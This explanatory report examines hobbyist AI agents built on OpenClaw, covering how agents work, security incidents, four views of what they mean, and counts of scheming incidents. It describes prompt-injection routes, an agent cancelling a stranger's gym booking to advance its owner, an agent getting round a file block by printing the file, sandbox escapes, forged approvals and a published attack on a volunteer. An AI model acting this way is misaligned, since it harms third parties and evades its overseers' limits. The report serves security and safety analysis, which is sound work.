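# What hobbyist AI agents show about the risks of larger-scale use

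## Hobbyist agents: what they are and how they spread

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. Since late 2025, many individuals have installed agents on their own laptops, spare desktops and rented servers, and connected them to their email, calendars, files and chat accounts. These are hobbyist agents, and no security team looks after them. The most widely used software for running them is OpenClaw, a free, open-source framework. A framework is the software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and a way to communicate with its owner.

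OpenClaw suddenly became popular in January 2026. Within weeks, there were public reports of leaked passwords, malicious add-ons and agents that did things nobody had asked for. Companies and governments now deploy agents that work on the same principle, so it matters whether these problems came from one hastily built piece of software or from agents in general.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. A framework turns the text into action by running the model in a loop. It first sends the model a block of text, called the context, which holds the owner's request, some standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. A tool is a function that the framework can run, such as reading a file, searching the web, executing a command or sending a message. The model's output is either a reply to the owner or a tool call, a structured request that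 names one tool and the values to run it with. If it is a tool call, the framework runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final reply or some limit stops the run.

The owner states a goal, and the model picks each step based on what is in its context at that moment, without a sequence fixed in advance by a programmer. The context includes material the tools have just brought in from outside, in the same stream of text as the owner's own words.

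Frameworks vary this loop a little. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes some agents that alternate between reasoning and acting, and others that write out a whole plan before they start. The loop is also used outside hobbyist projects. The AI company Anthropic offers software developers the loop from Claude Code, its programming agent, to build into their applications (Anthropic, *How the agent loop works*).

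OpenClaw agents can also appear to act unprompted. United Nations University describes a program that keeps running in the background and checks in at regular intervals while its owner sleeps. According to The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture*, the owner's messages are only one kind of input, and every kind starts an ordinary turn of the loop, so a timer that goes off at six in the morning has much the same effect as a text from the owner.

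### The parts of OpenClaw

The central component is the gateway, a process that runs continuously on the owner's machine and passes incoming messages to the agent. It connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Discord and Slack, so the owner can message the agent as they would any other contact.

The model usually runs on the servers of a provider the owner chooses, and OpenClaw sends it the context over the internet. Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the Chinese DeepSeek among the options. Although people often describe OpenClaw as local software, usually only its files and commands are local.

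Models retain nothing from one call to the next, so OpenClaw keeps the agent's memory in plain text files. One file holds lasting facts and decisions, another holds the owner's preferences, and a series of dated files serves as a diary. OpenClaw loads the long-term files when a session starts, and a scheduled background process, on by default, moves useful material from the diary into long-term memory. An owner can also write rules in long-term memory, such as one requiring the agent to ask before it sends any email. The model will read such a rule, but OpenClaw's documentation warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and points owners who want a firm limit to approval settings and sandboxing.

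A skill is an add-on that gives an agent written instructions for a task, often with scripts. Users install skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace that other users contribute to. Installing a skill can mean running a stranger's program, and OpenClaw advises owners to treat third-party skills as "untrusted code".

Finally, there is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. OpenClaw's standard sandbox runs the agent's tools inside a container (a sealed-off compartment of the operating system) with no network connection, while the gateway stays outside. But sandboxing is off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*.

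### One request, step by step

Suppose an owner asks the agent on Telegram to move Thursday's call with Dana to Friday afternoon and let her know. The request crosses several trust boundaries before the calendar changes. These are points where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted one and should be checked. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, the developers' catalogue of possible attacks, marks five.

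The message first reaches the gateway, at the boundary the developers call channel access. Strangers can also write to a chat account, so the gateway has to establish who sent the message. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most channels currently respond to an unknown sender with a pairing code by default and do not process the message. This check is very important because anyone who can message an agent can use everything the agent can access.

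The gateway then assigns the message to a session, the record of one conversation, which it labels by agent, channel and correspondent. Session isolation is also a boundary, meant to keep a colleague's remarks in a group chat apart from the owner's private thread. OpenClaw deliberately keeps this boundary weak. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that one gateway is meant for one person, or for a team whose members trust each other. By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read every session on the gateway.

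OpenClaw then assembles the context from its base instructions, the installed skills, the memory files and the new message. One of the skills might, for example, explain how to use the owner's calendar. If the owner got it from ClawHub a month ago, it crossed the supply-chain boundary at that point. ClawHub accepts skills only from people whose account on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, is at least 14 days old, and it scans submissions for known patterns of abuse. It can also run a virus scan and have a language model review the skill. None of these checks continue after installation. One of the known gaps OpenClaw lists is that nothing isolates a running skill from the agent's privileges.

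The model's first output is a tool call to read the calendar for Thursday and Friday. OpenClaw checks that the values have the right form, such as a date where a date belongs, and runs the call. At this boundary, called tool execution, text becomes an action on a real computer, and a sandbox or a request for the owner's approval could stop a bad call. On a standard installation with a single owner, commands run directly on the machine without approval prompts, which the project defends as a deliberate choice for ease of use. The diagram in the threat model labels a Docker sandbox as the default, but this means that Docker is the default kind of sandbox once an owner has turned sandboxing on.

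Friday at three is free, so the model requests Dana's latest email to check whether the time suits her. This brings external content into the context. The email is only data, but it arrives as text, which can be worded like a command. A prompt injection occurs when an agent reads something as data but obeys it as an instruction. OpenClaw wraps outside material in randomly generated tags and adds a security notice. Unlike the ordinary code at the gateway, which blocks strangers whatever they write, the tags help only to the extent that they influence the model's output.

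Dana has written that she is free after two. The model makes one call to move the event and another to send her a note. OpenClaw adds both results to the context, and the model writes a short confirmation, which ends the run. OpenClaw saves the exchange in the session's transcript. It may also save a line about Dana's Fridays in the day's notes, which a later session can load. The owner has seen two messages, the request and the confirmation.

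### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw 2.0

People have been running models in loops since at least March 2023, when the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT. Users gave this open-source program a goal, and it let OpenAI's GPT-4 prompt itself to work towards that goal, with access to web search and files. The technical publisher O'Reilly compares the mood around OpenClaw to the mood in the weeks after Auto-GPT's release.

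Auto-GPT's agents mostly failed at their tasks. They repeated work they had already finished, got sidetracked by sub-tasks and ran up bills for model use. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in only roughly 8,000 tokens, a few thousand words, so it soon lost access to earlier results. OpenAI had not yet given its models a dedicated format for tool calls, and Auto-GPT often could not parse what the model produced. Errors also accumulate over many steps. A model that gets 95% of its steps right will complete twenty in a row without a mistake only about 36% of the time. An agent this unreliable is frustrating but not very dangerous, and users had little reason to give it access to their email.

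By late 2025, models could work with far longer contexts and sustain long sequences of tool calls. On 24 November 2025, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published a side project named Warelay. He renamed it Clawdis in December and Clawdbot on 2 January 2026. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, it became Moltbot on 27 January. Three days later it became OpenClaw. Reports from that winter use the last three names for the same program.

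OpenClaw's growth came in late January, around the time of its last two renamings. O'Reilly reports that the project gained 25,000 GitHub stars in a single day, and United Nations University reports 60,000 in 72 hours. A star is a public bookmark that a registered user gives to a project. Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened the same week and added to the interest. By 2 March, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars, and developers had made 47,700 copies of its code to modify.

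On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that he planned for a non-profit foundation to take over the project. That weekend Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, remarked on how quickly an open-source project had attracted so much hype. AI.com had already advertised during the Super Bowl, and its founder was promising a version of OpenClaw that required no technical skill.

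The organisation behind OpenClaw grew more slowly than the project's audience. In *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, Osawa and Drew describe volunteers trying to keep up with the demands of a new kind of product. They describe a choice between staying an experimental project and becoming a tool that companies can rely on. GitHub has since interviewed several maintainers, including two of the foundation's staff, one of them its chief architect, and engineers from other firms. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026 with quicker installation, a redesigned interface and sessions that several people can share, but it left the sandbox off by default.

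### How many people use them

People run this software on their own machines, so there is no central register of users, and the figures people cite, most often stars, measure other things. A post from the end of October 2026, reproduced by Trendshift, gives OpenClaw 392,000 stars. Hermes Agent, a rival from the AI company Nous Research that adds a layer for self-improvement, has 254,000. Auto-GPT still has 187,000. Stars are a poor measure of use because people seldom take them back. OpenClaw is also gaining them more slowly. Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* recorded 372,800 on 19 May, about 126,000 more than at the beginning of March, but the next five months added only about 19,000.

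Download counts, by contrast, overstate the number of users. *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (ClawBeat, 2026) reports 4.7 million downloads in one week, though its headline refers to 4.7 million people. One person's installation can account for many downloads because updates and automated builds fetch the software repeatedly.

In a talk that The AI Corner quotes, Steinberger said that more than 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a change to the code over eight months, and that almost 3,000 had contributed code. Most users of any program never do any of these things, so the number who have run OpenClaw must be a good deal higher. Hundreds of thousands is a reasonable guess.

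NanoClaw, a rival with a smaller following, runs agents inside containers by default, while OpenClaw makes isolation optional. The most reliable user count is for a commercial product, Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. It had more than 250,000 daily users early on, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026). Some of Muse's files closely resemble OpenClaw's, and the head of Meta's AI laboratory acknowledged OpenClaw's influence. To run OpenClaw, people still need an account with a model provider, a machine that stays on and some comfort with typed commands, according to freeCodeCamp's guide. Muse requires none of this, so OpenClaw's design has now reached people who would never have installed OpenClaw.

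### Why this resembles a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event that nobody set up as research but that exposes many people to a new condition, so observers can learn from what happens to them. OpenClaw's developers came close to describing their project this way in their security guidance of February 2026, where they called it "both a product and an experiment" and told users that no perfectly secure set-up exists (OpenClaw, 2026).

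Developers who test agents before release mostly use simulated mailboxes, invented data and tasks written for the test. Hobbyists gave their agents real accounts and tasks no tester would have thought of, and left them running for weeks. The agents had few safeguards, which was bad for users but revealed much behavior that a strict sandbox would have prevented. Owners also ran different models inside the same framework, so a failure that occurs with all of them is unlikely to be caused by the peculiarities of one model. Hobbyists tend to post about their mishaps, which companies often keep private. Because the code and its revisions are also public, anyone can look up when the developers fixed a weakness and check whether the problem then stopped.

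Hobbyist use of AI agents is a poor experiment by laboratory standards. It has no control group, the users selected themselves, and public reports are not a representative sample of what went wrong. It can still help to separate two kinds of failure that call for different responses.

A tooling fault comes from missing or immature software protections, and ordinary engineering can remove it. One example is a gateway that accepts connections from the whole internet without a password. The developers can change that default, and on a regular installation OpenClaw's gateway now accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, though its container images still start out exposed. A lasting fault comes from how agents work or how people use them, so it returns after the software is repaired. For example, an agent has to read its owner's mail and write to its owner's calendar to reschedule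 a meeting. No patch will change that, so anything that goes wrong inside the agent can affect both the mail and the calendar.

Many failures are partly tooling faults and partly lasting ones. A missing approval prompt is a tooling fault, because engineers can add one before every risky command. But if owners grow tired of the prompts and approve them all unread, the failure can still happen. Lasting faults can also become more or less serious over time. As models improve, they may misread requests less often, but they can also do more with the same access when they misread one.

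## Four views of what the incidents mean

In August 2026 Willison quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent whose owner wanted a place at an Australian gym. The gym's booking system did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation had made it. The agent discovered this, tested it by cancelling the first person's place on the waiting list, and told its owner "you've moved from #4 to #3 already".

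People could react to the gym incident in four ways, which correspond to four general views of the incidents since January 2026. They could blame the gym's website, since programmers have known for decades how to prevent this kind of flaw. They could also blame the arrangement, in which a program holds a person's account and picks its own steps. People who worry about stronger AI systems will point out that the agent found the flaw by itself. Sceptics will want to see the whole conversation before they conclude anything from one message. The views differ mainly in what they imply for the next few years, and many people accept parts of more than one.

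### Young software

Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, thinks that most of the alarm concerns ordinary bugs, and that the project has been fixing them quickly because so many people are looking. He concedes in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, on the OpenClaw blog, that nothing which runs tools, holds credentials and installs plugins is safe by default. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, people filed 1,309 security advisories (formal vulnerability reports) against OpenClaw. The project published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 advisories that submitters had marked critical. Many of the invalid reports described the program working as intended, along the lines of "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution, where an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine).

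In *State of the Claw*, a 2026 talk, Steinberger also objected to the standard severity scores because they ignore how people set the software up. One flaw with the highest possible score let a device with reduced permissions gain full ones. Steinberger answered that hardly anyone uses reduced permissions, since most people either have access to a gateway or have none.

He acknowledges real bugs, including faulty authentication, ways out of the sandbox and mistakes in the approval system. But security engineers have seen all of these before. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the concerns to Fortune (2026) as classic ones, such as owners granting more permissions than they realise. Jesse Merhi, a security engineer whom the software company Atlassian assigned to OpenClaw full-time in April, goes further in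 *How I Accidentally Ended Up Helping Secure OpenClaw* (2026), calling the field "a compression of a bunch of old problems into one very fast product". The old problems are untrusted input, compromised suppliers and text that ends up running as a command.

Some of the project's harshest critics describe the faults in much the same way. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw* says that the framework had no signing of components, no audit trail and access rules that existed only as text in a prompt, and that any first-week security review would have caught this. Developers know how to fix these faults. The trade publication CSO made a related argument about the gym incident. As ClawBeat's *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026) summarises it, agents are far more likely to exploit the hundreds of millions of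 badly secured interfaces already online than to escape from anyone's control, so companies should secure those interfaces first.

Merhi's roadmap for OpenClaw, published in May 2026, shows what the repairs involve. An agent constantly fetches web addresses supplied by others, and some could lead to private machines on the owner's network. OpenClaw first tried checking each address before fetching it. This failed because the computer looks up the address twice, once for the check and once for the fetch, and an attacker can change the result in between. The newer approach routes traffic through a proxy, an intermediate program that can apply the owner's rules when a connection is made. Merhi acknowledges that some kinds of traffic can still bypass the proxy.

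The developers also try to stop old mistakes from coming back. After they patch a flaw, they can write a rule that searches the code for the same pattern. By May they had 148 such rules, which ran on every proposed change. The project also has more people for this work than it had in January, because the OpenClaw Foundation now employs engineers and Tencent has supplied full-time maintainers.

Holders of this view expect better models to help as well. Merhi thinks models are getting good at doing what people tell them, "and so the risk is lowering steeply". *Prompt injection*, a page of OpenClaw's official documentation, cites a contest in which people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents. The attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same page warns that attackers who tailor their attacks to a particular defence have beaten some of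 the best defences more than 80% of the time, and it tells owners to keep hard limits whatever model they use.

The optimism has limits. The roadmap ends with the statement "We are not going to promise risk-free agents." Steinberger told GitHub that it is hard to balance convenience against safe defaults, and users complained when the project tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace.

### The design of agents

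Willison's argument predates OpenClaw. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that are dangerous in combination: reading private data, taking in content that an attacker could have written, and communicating with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the owner's data and send it away. Removing any one of them prevents this particular theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to reach the agent or no way to get the data out.

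The weakness arises because a model receives all its text in a single stream and cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. In Willison's example, an attacker emails somebody's assistant, claiming that the owner wants password-reset messages forwarded to a new address and then deleted. An email account can supply the whole trifecta by itself, since it holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and sends mail out. An agent can also leak data less obviously than by email, by loading an image from an attacker's server with the stolen data written into the image's address.

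By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen products in which people had demonstrated this attack, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's Bard. The vendors had fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. But a vendor can only fix its own product. Users who combine tools from different sources can recreate the trifecta without noticing, and a personal agent is largely a way to combine tools.

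Willison is equally sceptical of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks. If an attacker sends fifty differently worded emails and the filter has an independent 95% chance of stopping each one, at least one will get through about 92% of the time. Attackers can also vary their requests in many ways. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes requests that a model refuses as plain text but may accept as a picture made of typed characters or a photograph of a billboard.

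The other half of the design problem is authority. Operating systems normally keep one application from reading another's data. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the security researcher Nathan Hamiel, who argues that this protection does not apply to agents because "These systems are operating as 'you'." Shea-Blymyer's account in Fortune similarly notes that permission mistakes are an old problem, but that agents, unlike ordinary apps, decide for themselves when to use their permissions and how to chain them together, so a small mistake can spread much further.

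A working draft on AI security policy by ekr (2026) warns that models can misbehave and cause serious damage even when nobody is trying to make them. It adds that nobody yet knows how to remove this risk entirely.

To explain why people keep using a design with a known security flaw, Willison cites Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has found many such attacks. Rehberger applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" to AI. The term describes how an organisation skips a safety rule, sees nothing bad happen, concludes that the rule was unnecessary, and keeps skipping it until the unsafe practice becomes routine. NASA, for example, flew several space shuttles with damaged seals before a failed seal destroyed Challenger in 1986. Willison (2025) quotes Rehberger as saying that organisations using AI "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence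 of robust security".

In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) called OpenClaw his "current pick for most likely to result in a Challenger disaster". He noted that people were buying separate Mac minis to protect their main computers, but then connecting the new machines to their real email. He expected them to take bigger and bigger risks until something terrible happened. On this account, more reliable models also create a risk, because owners trust their agents with more after each month without an accident.

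Willison has since softened his position somewhat. In June 2026 Willison (2026) wrote about a contest in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to try to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent by email. Some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. As a rule of thumb, no successes in 6,000 independent tries means that the true success rate is probably below 0.05%, though only for attacks like these. Willison agreed that the AI companies' training had made injection much harder, but he still advised against using agents where an attack could do irreversible damage.

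In August, Anthropic announced that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode, in which software rather than the user screens each action. Willison wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong about the disaster he had predicted, and asked for more independent confirmation. He also described an attack that he did not see how to stop. A software package comes with instructions to run a command before testing, supposedly to fetch files, but the command is a malicious program. Developers follow instructions like this all the time, so a model has little to distinguish the attack from normal work.

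He recommends removing one part of the trifecta, usually the ability to send data out. He praised OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing requests with fixed rules that no text can override.

### Growing capability

People who study loss of control, in which AI systems act outside the limits their operators set, see the hobbyist incidents mostly as early warnings. The harm in each case may be trivial, but they are concerned that an agent found a way past an obstacle, because stronger agents will find more ways past more important obstacles.

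The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, looked for such behavior in conversations posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It counted nearly 700 incidents of what it calls scheming, in which an AI system went against its user's intentions or acted covertly or deceptively. The centre is concerned because several of these behaviors "were previously reported only in experimental settings", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*. If that is right, the laboratory experiments were a fair guide to what would later happen in ordinary use, and the more alarming ones deserve more attention than they have had.

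*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), makes the argument about capability more directly. It concerns models from OpenAI and Anthropic that reached real systems during security tests. IST rates such events on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). It rated these Level 2 because the behavior had moved from test environments into real ones and several warning signs all pointed to agents taking resources without authorization.

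A particularly important detail for this view in IST's account is OpenAI's disclosure that earlier models had run into the same sandbox and given up. The flaw had been there all along, and it became dangerous when a model could exploit it. IST asks, without answering, whether similar incidents at two companies mean that the field has crossed a shared threshold.

IST found that the agents were focused on completing their tasks, and that difficult tasks seemed to make the behavior more likely. Scientific American similarly writes that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage", since a broad goal and real access are enough for them to find and exploit gaps in the rules.

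A November 2025 case shows the same thing on a small scale. Google's programming tool Antigravity blocked its agent from opening files that the user had marked as off limits. Researchers planted instructions on a web page telling the agent to collect passwords from one of those files. Willison recounts that two of the agent's tools could not open the file, so the agent ran a command that printed its contents instead. A less capable model might have stopped after the first tool failed. The restriction would then have looked adequate, and nobody would have had a reason to fix it.

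IST also lists the conditions its cases had in common. The developers or testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Hobbyist agents usually meet the last two conditions in everyday use.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, covers cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of its 44 cases, 25 combine overreach with some deception, but none involve an agent effectively disabling monitoring or erasing the evidence. People who hold the capability view would look for those steps next.

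### Weak evidence

Much of the public discussion began with Moltbook, the social network for agents, and much of what people believed about it was false. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) newsletter *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* reported that observers had noticed troubling patterns in the posts almost as soon as the site opened. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that the screenshots he was quoting were fake. The security company Wiz then found that the supposed society of agents was, in the words Roytburg quotes, "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

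Posts that agents really did write are hard to interpret too. Willison writes on his blog that he told the New York Times most of them were "complete slop". One bot posts about whether it is conscious, and others reply with science fiction from their training data. These exchanges show that models can continue a familiar kind of story, but not whether they would act on it.

Similar doubts apply to incidents outside Moltbook. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a programming library. Willison thought an agent might well do this unprompted, but pointed out that its owner could also have told it to, and an outsider could not easily tell which had happened.

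Steinberger raises a complaint of this kind about *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. In his post for OpenClaw he objects that the researchers had disabled the guardrails and given the agents broad access, and then presented the results as though ordinary users would get the same. (OpenClaw does leave its sandbox off by default, so that part of the set-up was not unusual.)

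The most developed case for caution is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but remained technologies that people ran. They object to the way both utopians and pessimists treat AI as something like a separate species. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argue that this does not require drastic policies.

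Their essay predates OpenClaw and so doesn't discuss these incidents, but its approach suggests investigating them like any other accident, by asking who set the system up, what access they gave it, and which safeguard was missing. Someone with this view can take a leaked password very seriously and still deny that we can learn anything from it about superintelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, provides some support for this position in Scientific American, where she traces agents' rule-bending to an older problem in machine learning. If weaker systems have long exploited gaps in their instructions, an agent doing so in 2026 is less of a sign of something new.

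### What each view predicts

Few of these people have made a forecast for each kind of failure, so the table partly extends their general arguments. It assumes that both software and models keep improving.

| Failure | Young software | Design | Capability | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed machines and leaked credentials | Become rare as defaults improve | Exposure falls, but each leak stays costly because an agent holds so many credentials | Exposure falls, but agents get better at finding and using credentials within their reach | Fall, as they did for earlier internet software |
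| Malicious skills | Fall with scanning and the blocking of bad releases | Continue, because a skill consists of instructions that the agent is meant to follow | Continue, and a hijacked agent can do more damage | Continue at about the level of other software marketplaces |
| Prompt injection | Rarely succeeds against strong models, and hard limits contain the rest | Succeeds less often but never stops, while owners put more at stake | Succeeds less often, with worse results when it does | Remains a real flaw, but demonstrations reveal little about how often criminals use it |
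| Runaway actions | Fall as models follow instructions better | Continue wherever agents have broad authority | Shift from clumsy mistakes to skilful ways around obstacles | Reports rise and fall with publicity, and the true rate stays unclear |
| Failures of supervision | Fall as agents ask for approval less often and more clearly | Get worse as good results make owners careless | Get worse as agents outpace the people and systems watching them | Resemble other human error, which rules and training reduce |
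| Trouble between agents | Falls if each agent serves one trusted person | Grows, because one agent's output is another's untrusted input | Grows if agents begin to work together | Mostly disappears once people's own posts are set aside |

The four views differ least on exposed machines, where everyone expects better software to help, and most on runaway actions. Developers are trying to build agents that follow instructions more closely, which should make runaway actions less common, and that are also better at getting past obstacles, which could make the ones that still happen worse.

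### Where the views part

Steinberger and Willison agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests. In *State of the Claw*, Steinberger accepts that private data, untrusted content and outside communication make a dangerous combination, and describes the trade-off as inherent in all powerful agents. Under OpenClaw's security policy, operators should assume that prompt injection can manipulate the agent, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools*. The policy does not count injection by itself as a vulnerability. Steinberger thinks the project should provide firm boundaries around a model that may misbehave, and owners should use them. Willison doubts that owners will. Whether they do depends largely on how useful the agent remains with those boundaries in place.

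They also differ over what would count as safe. An owner may accept a model that makes a harmful mistake once in a thousand tasks, much as people accept the risk of driving, and someone who mainly fears accidents will be impressed if that rate falls. But an attacker picks tasks deliberately and can keep trying until something works, so someone who mainly fears attackers will want a limit that holds whatever the model does.

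Merhi and IST disagree about the effect of better models, but both could be right. Models may be getting better at obeying instructions and also better at finding ways to complete a task that no instruction forbids. The gym agent's owner, for example, had presumably never thought to forbid cancelling strangers' reservations. Separating the two effects would require giving successive models the same task, permissions and obstacle, and seeing which ones stop. OpenAI's comparison with its earlier models is a rare example, but it comes from a security test in which the models were supposed to look for weaknesses.

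It is also unclear whether small overreach and serious loss of control are the same problem. IST's scale ranks them as different degrees of one problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think the damage an agent can do depends heavily on what people connect it to, which people can choose to limit. A rise in minor incidents would worry IST, but Narayanan and Kapoor would first want to know how many more people had started using agents and how many of them had begun posting about it.

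## What incident reports can and cannot show

Two groups of researchers have tried to count agent incidents from public reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched X for cases in which AI systems acted against their users' wishes, and a team at York University in Toronto searched Reddit and GitHub for security problems in OpenClaw. A good count would help settle whether minor overreach is an early warning. But both counts depend on what people chose to publish, which limits their use for forecasting.

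### Counting misbehavior on X

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers did not intend. Few real incidents clearly involve both secrecy and an unintended goal, so the paper also counts "scheming-related" behavior, which needs only one of the two and can include an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

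The first step was a keyword search for posts that mentioned an AI system, contained a word suggesting misconduct or alarm (such as "exfiltrate" or "yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chat. It found 3,391,950 posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep any doubtful posts, discarded 94.6% of them, leaving 183,420.

Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post, including the text inside screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A 2 is an unsupported claim, and a 4 is unusual behavior that may have an innocent explanation. A 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which misconduct is more plausible than an ordinary error, although the evidence may be partial or the behavior minor. A 9 requires unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behavior. The instructions excluded jokes, plain mistakes and cases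 where someone had manipulated the system, so the count mostly leaves out prompt injection. The count covers chatbots and commercial programming tools as well as hobbyist agents.

The researchers set the cut-off at 5, which gave them 895 posts describing 698 separate incidents. Of the incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and none scored 9. In the only incident that scored 8, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182 incidents, so the total depends heavily on how strictly one scores borderline screenshots.

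To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.70 against each other, and Claude scored 0.77 against their combined judgement. This is decent, but the team had picked Claude as the best of nine models on those same posts, which inflates its score a little. The test posts also contained plenty of real examples, but only about one in 200 of the posts Claude screened reached the cut-off. If Claude wrongly passed one post in 400, about half of the 895 posts that reached the cut-off would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts can't rule that out.

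Duplicates were another difficulty. One story, about an OpenClaw agent deleting the email of a director at Meta, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The researchers grouped posts with similar wording, merged groups that shared a product and an action within 60 days, and read every group of three or more posts by hand. Some duplicates seem to have remained. The team counted five posts about the programming tool Replit as five incidents, although it described two as later reports of events already on the list and one as a round-up.

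Most of the incidents did little lasting harm, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic cases. They add that the worst losses, such as deleted databases, may have come from agents misreading their instructions.

The rise in incidents attracted attention. There were 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449. The difference between the two increases is far too large to be due to chance.

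### The trend after March

The Centre has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. In the 30 days to 7 August it recorded 338, or 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

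The count roughly halved after the last month of the original study, then recovered in July. The rate was 10.0 a day in that last month and 9.9 a day in July. Much of the press coverage led with the near doubling from June to July.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues fitted a growth rate of about 47% a month to their five months of data. If incidents had kept growing at that rate from late February, there would have been about 60 a day by mid-July. Assuming the Observatory kept its method the same, a forecast based on that trend would have been wrong by a factor of six in less than five months.

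The severity of the incidents may matter more than their number. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory rates a growing share of cases as more severe, because they involve more deception or depart further from what the user wanted. Most still did no significant harm. The examples include agents that forged their owners' approval, and the Australian gym booking.

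### The missing denominator

The number of incidents that reach the Observatory (R) is roughly the product of how much people use agents (U), how often an agent misbehaves in a given amount of use (m), and how likely the user is to post good evidence when it does (p).

R = U × m × p

Of the three, only m describes how agents behave, and only m is essential to a forecast about future agents. Nobody outside the AI companies can measure it.

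Between the first and last months of the study, R rose 4.9-fold. If the 1.7-fold rise in posts on the subject is a fair estimate of the growth in p, then U × m rose 2.9-fold (4.9 / 1.7). If people used agents 2.9 times as much in late winter as in October, the rate of misbehavior did not change. If use only doubled, the rate rose by about 45%, and if use grew fivefold, the rate fell by about 42%.

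Growth of 2.9 times is easy to believe. OpenClaw did not exist during the study's first month and had become very popular by the last. Several new models built for long programming tasks also came out during the study. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list these releases and accept that wider use could explain the increase. They say measuring a model's propensity to scheme would require counting the interactions in which it could have schemed but did not.

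The figure of 1.7 is also unreliable. If agents misbehaved more, people would post more about it, so dividing by the number of posts removes part of the real increase. But dividing doesn't correct for better evidence. People who have seen other users' screenshots learn to post their own, and a well-documented post is more likely to score 5. The share of screened posts that reached the cut-off rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, and the researchers acknowledge that better reporting could be part of the reason.

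Growth remained highly significant in a regression that controlled for the daily number of posts about scheming and of negative posts about AI, though the rate works out to about 27% a month instead of 47%. Neither control measures how much people use agents, so the regression doesn't resolve the main problem, which is that growth in reports may reflect growth in use.

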